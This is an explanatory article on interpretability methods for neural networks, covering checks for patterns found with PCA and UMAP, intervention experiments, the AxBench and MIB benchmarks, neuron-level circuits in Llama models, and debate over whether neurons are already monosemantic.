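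A similar problem can arise when we add new inputs to an existing map. Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to single-cell data, then used it to place points drawn at random from a uniform distribution. The random points took on a structure similar to the cells'. So if we fitted a map to ordinary chats and then added prompts of a new kind, the prompts might land in existing clusters even if their activations were unlike any in those clusters. We can catch this by checking whether each new activation vector is farther from its nearest neighbours in the original data than the original vectors typically are from theirs.

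## How can one tell whether the model uses a pattern found this way?

Suppose we record a model's activations on 400 emails, run PCA and find that polite and rude emails form separate groups. We might conclude from the plot that the groups really differ in this sample, that other emails would separate in the same way, and that the model's replies depend on the direction between the groups. We can check the first claim by comparing the plot with ones made from shuffled labels. To check the second we need new emails, and to check the third we have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

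The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they advise care about what to conclude from its presence. We might be able to read politeness from the activations just because the email contained polite words, even if no later layer uses it.

### Shuffled labels, new data and rotated axes

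Shuffling matters most when we have looked at many components. Suppose we correlate ten components with 20 properties of 400 emails. An unrelated pair usually has a correlation within about 0.05 of zero, but the largest of 200 such correlations will be around 0.15. To account for this, we can shuffle the labels, recompute all 200 correlations, keep the largest, and repeat this 999 times. If nine of the shuffles match or exceed the real maximum, the p-value is $(9+1)/(999+1) = 0.01$. If the rows are tokens, we should shuffle the labels of whole texts, because tokens from the same text are similar. If the rows follow an order, even this is too weak a test, because smoothness alone can produce striking curves.

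With new data, we should project the new inputs onto the old components. If we refit PCA, we only learn that some component separates the groups, and it may not be the one we found before. Testing more than one kind of new data also helps. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, for example, sometimes reversed when the form of the statements changed.

Rotating the activations at random and rerunning the analysis tests whether a pattern depends on the axes. PCA and Euclidean UMAP give the same result after any rotation by design, so the test is useless as a control for them. It is a good control for single neurons or coordinates, and the BERT coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied failed it.

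### Untrained networks can look interpretable

A pattern can pass all these checks and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of randomized versions of the same models. In some versions they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in others they kept the trained token embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for a token each time it appeared, which left almost nothing stable to find.

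A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar for the two versions.

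The features differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A description of such a feature, such as "the word Tuesday", is easy to write and scores very well, but a network doesn't need training to have features like this.

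Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve structure from their input. Suppose the input vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the strengths of many features, most of them near zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

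The features now have different directions, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same and just as sparse. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The same argument applies to PCA, NMF and UMAP. A large random matrix roughly preserves relative distances, so a UMAP map of an untrained network may well show separate clusters for different words. Strong directions in the embeddings may also reappear as principal components. A useful check is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and attribute to training only what the copy lacks. The randomisation should preserve the size of the weights, because Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did.

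Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more than this in trained models, and they mention work on chess by Karvonen and others in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A pattern that appears in both trained and random models may also be important to the trained model. For instance, every language model uses the identity of the current token, which is already present in the activations before training starts.

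### Removing, adding and swapping

To find out whether the output depends on a direction, we have to intervene on it. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a direction of length 1, $\mathbf{h}$ an activation vector, $s = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ its score, and $\bar{s}$ the average score over a dataset. The three usual interventions are

$$\text{remove: } \mathbf{h} - (s - \bar{s})\,\mathbf{v} \qquad \text{add: } \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v} \qquad \text{swap: } \mathbf{h} + (s' - s)\,\mathbf{v}$$

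where $\alpha$ is a strength we choose and $s'$ is the score of a second input. With $\mathbf{v} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the vector $(3, -1)$ has a score of 1 and $(2, 6)$ has a score of 6. Swapping the second score into the first vector gives $(3, -1) + 5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (6, 3)$, which has a score of 6 and is otherwise unchanged.

Removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the variation along $\mathbf{v}$, and addition tests whether more of $\mathbf{v}$ is enough to change that behaviour. Both can put the network in a state that no real input produces. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) mentions this risk for its own ablations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) prefers swaps because a swap sets a component only to values it takes on real inputs. This is a good reason, but when we swap one direction, the rest of the vector still comes from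 the first input, so the combination $(6, 3)$ may never occur naturally.

Any large enough change will disturb the output, so we need to compare the effect with that of an equally large change along a random direction. For addition, this means using the same $\alpha$. For removal, a fairer control than removing the random direction is to move each vector along it by as much as the removal moved the vector along $\mathbf{v}$. If a component explains 10% of the variance in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction explains about 0.024% on average, so removing the random direction changes the activations about 20 times less. Almost any principal component would look important by comparison. We also need more than one random direction, and a few dozen would show how much the effect varies.

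Random controls can show that a sensible-looking method does no better than chance. Part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that carry out a task. One task is to work out from a sentence who receives an object. Each method's score is the difference in behaviour between its circuits and the full model, so 0 is best. Random circuits scored 0.69 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B. A method that chose connections by similarity, without any interventions, did worse than the random circuits, scoring 0.75 and 0.83. One of the best methods, which estimates the effects of swaps from gradients, scored 0.04 and 0.01.

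### Why one intervention rarely settles the question

The model may use a direction even if steering with it doesn't produce the change we expect. The steering strength may be too low, or so high that the text becomes gibberish before the concept appears. The model may read the direction in an earlier layer than the one we steer, or only on certain inputs. We may also have mislabeled the direction and be looking for the wrong change. Removing a direction may also have no effect because the same information is available elsewhere. This may be why Antverg and Belinkov learned much less from zeroing coordinates than from shifting them.

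A successful intervention is easier to misread than a failed one. If we add the unembedding vector for "bridge" to the final residual stream, the model becomes more likely to write "bridge", even if its activations never vary along that direction on ordinary text, because the addition directly raises that word's logit.

Swaps can mislead in the same way. Suppose the first of two activations is 1 for polite emails and −1 for rude ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, and the output is equal to it. The model therefore ignores politeness. Now take $\mathbf{v} = (0.71,\ 0.71)$ and swap the score of a polite email, $(1, 0)$, into a rude one, $(-1, 0)$:

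$$(-1,\ 0) + 1.41\,(0.71,\ 0.71) = (0,\ 1)$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the model used politeness. But the swap detected a real difference in the first activation and moved the second activation to a value it never normally has.

PCA's first component here is $(1, 0)$, not $\mathbf{v}$, because only the first activation varies. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ has no effect. The risk is greater when we search for the direction whose swap has the largest effect, which in this example is $\mathbf{v}$. To catch the problem, we can check whether the changed activations lie within the range of real ones. We can also split the direction into parts and swap each part separately.

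The best evidence that a model normally uses a direction comes from several interventions that agree. Removing the direction on ordinary inputs should damage the relevant behaviour and little else, and swapping in values that occur naturally should change the output as predicted. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw factor met the first condition.

### AxBench: a first component against labelled examples

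Two benchmarks from 2025 compare PCA with other methods under the same conditions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts, taken from published descriptions of SAE features, in each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 72 responses that a language model wrote to express it and 72 ordinary responses without it.

The detection test measured how well each method separated new texts that contained the concept from texts that did not. Some of the texts without the concept were made deliberately hard by using a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the researchers added the method's direction to the model's activations while it responded to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic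 mean of the three, so a response that fails on any of them gets a low score. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tests) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

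PCA ranked tenth of twelve methods in both tests. Its detection score was better than chance, which Wu and colleagues found impressive for a method that uses no labels, but its steering was very weak.

"PCA" here means only the first component of the 72 responses that express the concept. Centring removes most of what those responses share, including the concept, so there is little reason to expect the first component to represent it. Adding the negative examples made no significant difference, presumably because the concept still accounted for too little of the variance. Averaging over many responses before applying PCA, as Lu and colleagues did for each role, may reduce this problem.

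The linear probe is a useful warning about reading too much into detection. It was nearly the best detector and one of the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength $c$ and an unrelated property of strength $u$ produce the activations

$$\mathbf{h} = c\,(1,\ 0) + u\,(1,\ 1)$$

The dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with $(1, -1)$ is exactly $c$, so $(1, -1)$ detects the concept perfectly. But adding $(1, -1)$ to $\mathbf{h}$ raises $c$ by 2 and lowers $u$ by 1. To change only the concept, we need to add $(1, 0)$ instead. The detection test may also be fairly easy, because a classifier that just counted words reached 0.914.

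Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also tuned each feature's strength on more responses than Wu and colleagues had used. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. The features still did worse than prompting.

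Randomly chosen features with their published descriptions did about as badly as before. So a feature can fail a steering test because someone described it wrongly, and this may explain much of the low SAE score in AxBench. The new result applies only to selected features, though, so it doesn't show how well a typical one steers. Simpler concepts may have helped too, since prompting also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest PCA, but better selection would probably help its components too.

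### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: choosing among all components

In the other part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues start with a specific hypothesis about the steps a model takes, such as carrying the one in two-digit addition. If we run the model on 17 + 25 but swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the hypothesis predicts the answer 32 instead of 42. A method has to find which part of the activations to swap, and its score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

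They compared several ways of dividing up a vector: its own coordinates, principal components, SAE features, and directions from distributed alignment search (DAS), which are trained on labelled examples to make the swaps succeed. For the first three, they trained a mask on labelled examples to select which parts to swap. As the simplest baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

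| What the swap should change | Whole vector | Coordinates | PCA | SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position of the answer | 47 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 |
| Science questions: letter of the answer | 68 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 88 |
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 46 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 77 |
| Colour questions: letter of the answer | 77 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 94 |
| Addition: the carry | 35 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 54 |
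| Cities: continent | 53 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 75 |
| Cities: country | 47 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| Cities: language | 47 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 63 |

PCA clearly beat SAEs on the science questions and did slightly worse on the cities. It did much worse on the colour questions, probably because there were only about 100 examples for calculating the components. No method did well on the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may not store it along directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on this benchmark, in which methods with nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements in locating variables.

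The results of the two benchmarks are compatible because they use PCA differently. AxBench used one component, chosen by variance. Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to select from all the components with a mask, and a complete set of principal components is only a rotation of the activations, so it loses no information. If the position of the answer is mostly on components 12 and 40, the mask can select them, but a method that uses only the first component would miss them. The change Mueller and colleagues required was also smaller. A swap has to move the model to another of a few possible answers using natural values, while steering in AxBench has to bring a concept into a whole fluent response.

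The coordinates did as well as PCA or better in most rows, which seems surprising for the residual stream. But this doesn't mean that a single coordinate is readable, because the mask can choose many coordinates at once, and swapping a large share of them changes part of every direction. Running the same test on randomly rotated coordinates would show how much the original axes contribute. For the letter of the answer, swapping the whole vector also worked every time in the best layer, so a successful swap may show only that we have found the right layer and token.

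### Choosing directions by their effect

One could therefore change PCA to rank directions by their effect on the model rather than by how much the activations vary along them. Bushnaq and colleagues' Local Interaction Basis (LIB) does this in three steps.

1. Run PCA on a layer, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others so that each has variance 1.
2. For each input $x$, calculate the Jacobian $J(x)$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which feature $i$ of the next layer changes as direction $j$ of this layer changes.
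3. Find the eigenvectors of the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$ over all inputs. The eigenvalues measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer, so directions with an eigenvalue near zero can go.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. Suppose a layer has two coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the next layer receives five times the second coordinate and nothing from the first. PCA ranks the first coordinate top, with 99% of the variance. After the rescaling, the Jacobian is $(0,\ 5)$, so

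$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and LIB drops the first coordinate entirely. Like PCA, it gives the same directions after a rotation of the activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried the local interaction basis (LIB) on small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In the middle layer of five such networks, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components and 3 among LIB's. But LIB's remaining directions were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's.

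The clearest success was in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. LIB found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. In the final layer, the direction alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction might also have had another function. To test this, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its correct group. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that most of the remaining variation was noise.

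LIB did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA found similar ones. Most other directions were hard to interpret with either method. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between directions in neighbouring layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but this was true of PCA too, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. They subjectively judged SAE features easier to interpret than LIB's.

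Superposition could explain this, because LIB can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew about this limit and chose to test whether a simpler account, with no more features than dimensions, would be enough. LIB's averaging of effects over the whole dataset could also be a reason. A direction that matters a great deal for one token in 10,000 contributes little to that average, just as it contributes little to the variance.

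## When is it enough to read the neurons directly?

The Local Interaction Basis finds new directions and ranks them by their effect on the next layer. A simpler option is to keep the neurons and rank those by their effect on the model's output. Whether this is enough depends on what we want to know:

- **A behaviour:** a small set of neurons accounts for one thing the model does, such as choosing between "is" and "are".
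- **Single neurons:** each neuron has a short, correct description.
- **The whole layer:** we understand what all the neurons do together. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for pursuing this goal for entire networks.

Finding the neurons that produce a behaviour and describing what each neuron does are separate tasks, and succeeding at one doesn't necessarily mean we can do the other. For example, we could find the neurons that determine whether a model writes "is" or "are" without being able to describe any of them.

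### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons can account for a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark by Marks and others in which the model must choose the right form of a verb. Each sentence has a partner that requires the other form.

| Type of sentence | Sentence | Next word | Partner | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
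| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each type, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. The chosen neurons form a circuit. A neuron counts separately at each token position, so the same neuron can appear in a circuit more than once.

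Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set all the neurons outside it to their average values over a dataset and measured $m$ again. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. This gives two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

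$M$ is the full model. In $C$, only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations. In $\overline{C}$, only the neurons outside the circuit do, and in $\varnothing$, none do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose $m$ is 5 for the full model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If the other neurons alone give 1.2, the completeness is $0.2/4 = 0.05$. If the model had a second set of neurons that could do the same job, removing the circuit would leave $m$ near 5, and the completeness would be close to 1.

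Testing every possible circuit would take too long, so the researchers gave each neuron an attribution score and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the average slope of $m$ as the activation moves from one value to the other.

With this method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection and had eight times as many features as the space has dimensions.

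A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks. RelP takes one, because it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given input. It also halves the slopes where a gated MLP multiplies two values. If the values are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but each value times its slope is also 6, so the two add up to 12. Halving the slopes brings the total back to 6.

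With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP's approximations can't have inflated this result, because RelP was only used to choose the neurons, which the researchers then tested in the original model. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

These 200 neurons don't do the whole task. The attention blocks are not part of the comparison and run as usual. The average activations also provide whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit explains the choice between singular and plural, but not why the model predicts a verb. The circuit is also less compact in connections than in neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

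### Why MLP outputs made neurons look worse

Earlier work on circuits usually compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis. The output is $\mathbf{m} = W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{h}$, so each neuron adds its activation times one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and most columns affect many coordinates.

Suppose a single neuron tracks whether the subject is plural. It writes a vector of length 1 to the 4,096 output coordinates, with every entry either 1/64 or −1/64, and a later layer reads along the same direction. Each coordinate then carries 1/4,096 of the signal. To preserve 90% of the signal, we need either this one neuron or about 3,700 output coordinates. Real output weights are less even, so fewer coordinates would be enough, but each coordinate also mixes contributions from up to 14,336 neurons.

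Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference in circuit size. This is plausible, but MLP activations and outputs also differ in other ways. There are 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, and the highest attribution scores for outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while those for neurons were spread more evenly through the model. We could isolate the effect of the axes by randomly rotating the MLP activations and tracing the circuits again. This would also show how much of the result comes from ranking units by effect, since ranking will find some influential units whichever axes are used.

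### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement circuits show that few neurons are needed, but not whether those neurons correspond to steps a person would recognise. Arora and colleagues therefore looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and others had used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, to find such steps in another model.

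For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. They then used Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions to pick 23 neurons by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same six categories appear in work by Lindsey and colleagues.

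They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. The researchers scaled its activation between 0 and 2 times its usual value on 50 questions of this kind. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

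This is good evidence that these 23 neurons take part in the reasoning, but the researchers chose them for their meaningful descriptions, so it doesn't show that most neurons in the circuit are readable. The other 234, or 91% of the circuit, may be much harder to describe.

### Small circuits can contain confusing neurons

Some neurons in the same project had a clear role in a task but a poor description. Arora and colleagues used 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 to look for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum, and found at least one for each digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 separated them from other sums almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its description was about the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years in texts on US presidents, although its example years did end in 7.

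The descriptions come from general text, so they can be right about most of what activates a neuron but miss its role in adding numbers. We then know what the neuron contributes to one behaviour but can't give it a single short description.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits also seem to have several meanings. One in layer 19 has negative activations on English plural subjects, such as "they". Its positive activations are less consistent, but often fall on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". In layer 30, the neuron with the highest attribution score responds to "it" at one end of its range and to Russian nouns and pronouns at the other. The two ends of each neuron's range might represent related grammatical properties, but it would be hard to guess one from the other.

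Arora and colleagues claim only that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions need to improve.

The tasks are also narrow, since the main results come from four sentence templates where the answer is one of two verb forms. It is much harder to define a single score for whether a model is deceiving someone, or to find two texts that differ only in whether it is. We don't know how many neurons a circuit for such a behaviour would need.

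### The case against switching to SAE features

Arora and colleagues point out several problems with SAE features that make them less reliable, so unclear neurons are not a strong reason to use those features instead.

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a circuit built from its features needs an extra term for the error, which has no interpretation. MLP neurons have no reconstruction error because their activations are the values the model itself uses.

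One feature in a small SAE can also split into several in a larger one, as when a feature for dogs becomes separate features for different breeds. Or one feature can absorb part of another, leaving the second inactive on some inputs that fit its label. For example, a feature labeled "begins with S" might stay off at "snake" because the SAE's feature for snakes already includes the first letter.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show which features are real. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on a Stanford University site, notes that different sets of features can fit equally well at the same level of sparsity. Increasing sparsity tends to make the features look more interpretable but represent the model less faithfully.

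Using SAEs throughout training also takes a lot of compute, because the dictionary has to change as the activations do. The neurons can be read at every checkpoint without fitting a dictionary.

Neurons are still hard to read. Bricken and colleagues' rater found SAE features far clearer than neurons, though only in a tiny model. But for tracing a specified behaviour, it seems sensible to try the neurons first and train an SAE only if it adds something. Arora and colleagues recommend that evaluations of new dictionary methods at least include MLP neurons for comparison.

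### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed much more broadly, in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons already have one main meaning. Cammarata helped write OpenAI's 2023 paper on automatic descriptions and had previously supported superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons.

He now thinks that most of these neurons come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

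Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had often used it as an example of arbitrary mixing. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr" and to apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

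Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's range, since gated neurons can take large values of either sign. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better, because a neuron that responds to French at one end and to tax law at the other has two clean poles even though its meanings are unrelated.

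For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023, and that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. The sample is large enough for a rough estimate, but the two numbers measure different things, because the 2023 project used a simulator to score descriptions of neurons, and the description of a neuron with one main meaning can still score badly. The blogger thezvi objects similarly to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen.

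Cammarata also argues that understanding a network gets easier as we learn more about it. He says each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, and that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. In 2023, however, OpenAI found fewer well-described neurons in larger GPT-2 models. Cammarata thinks studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative.

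#### How much can one meaning include?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and said several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

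This is hard to settle by reading examples, because people can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and attributes this to their all coming from Italy. That would be a good explanation only if the neuron also responded to Italian shoes and ignored Japanese sports cars. The V-shape explanation has passed some checks of this kind, since it predicts responses beyond cats and cars and fits the weak response to rounded shapes.

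Auditing random directions with the same tools and the same definition of one meaning would help. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison, BERT's coordinates did no better than random directions. If 60% of random directions in Qwen also had "one main job", the 90% figure would be much less impressive.

Gurnee and colleagues found compound-word neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases, which also fits superposition better than recursive generalisation. Both explanations may be right, with superposition more common in small models or early layers.

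Nanda's other objection is about understanding the whole model. He points out that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with one for socks. Describing each neuron separately would not reveal this. There would also be many neurons left to explain, since 2% to 4% of the poles in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B is about 18,000 to 37,000.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. For now, his results are a good reason to look again at neurons that seem polysemantic, but the 90% figure is too preliminary to rely on.

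### Building networks with readable neurons

Researchers have also tried to change the network so that its neurons are easier to read. In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \odot \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Softmax gives large values most of the weight, so SoLU weakens a feature more when it is spread over several neurons than when it is concentrated in one. It sends $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ to about $(3.79,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$, which keeps 95% of the vector's length. The vector $(2.83,\ 2.83,\ 0,\ 0)$ is just as long, but SoLU sends it to about $(1.33,\ 1.33,\ 0,\ 0)$, which keeps only 47%.

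About 60% of the neurons seemed interpretable in models using the softmax linear unit (SoLU) activation function, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but only with an extra LayerNorm after the activation function. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a forum post about the work, notes that the interpretability ratings seem to have come from only three people.

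The LayerNorm may also have made superposition possible again. It rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, so a feature spread across several neurons can become large again whenever no single neuron dominates. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read while hiding others.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead. They trained models similar to GPT-2 with most of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

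In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two MLP neurons in the first layer. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The whole circuit, including its connections, is small enough to follow by hand.

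Some of the readable parts were coordinates of the residual stream, which are usually hard to interpret. They can be readable here because the limit on connections leaves many weights at zero, which gives the stream a privileged basis. If we rotated the stream, the rotated weight matrices would have few zeros left.

However, sparser weights make the models less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. In a summary of the work, they say they don't expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it.

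### Conditions for reading neurons directly

For an ordinary language model, the evidence supports reading neurons directly if four conditions hold.

1. **There is a nonlinearity where we read.** In a transformer, this means the MLP activations and not the MLP outputs or the residual stream. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects something similar in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects attention and the residual stream to need other tools.
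2. **We have specified the behaviour.** We need a number to explain, such as the difference between two logits, and preferably pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters. A general question such as "what does this layer know?" gives us no way to choose neurons.
3. **Attribution selects the neurons.** A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer, so we should rank neurons by their estimated effect. It also helps to compare several tasks, because neurons that appear in every circuit tell us little about any one behaviour.
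4. **A causal check confirms the selection.** On new inputs, the selected neurons should preserve the behaviour when we set the others to their averages, and the behaviour should disappear when we do the reverse. Random sets of neurons, matched for layer and token position, should do much worse.

If a circuit passes these checks, we can say its neurons account for the behaviour on inputs like those we tested, even if we can't describe some of the neurons well. To claim that a neuron has one meaning in general, we also have to test its description on varied text outside the task.
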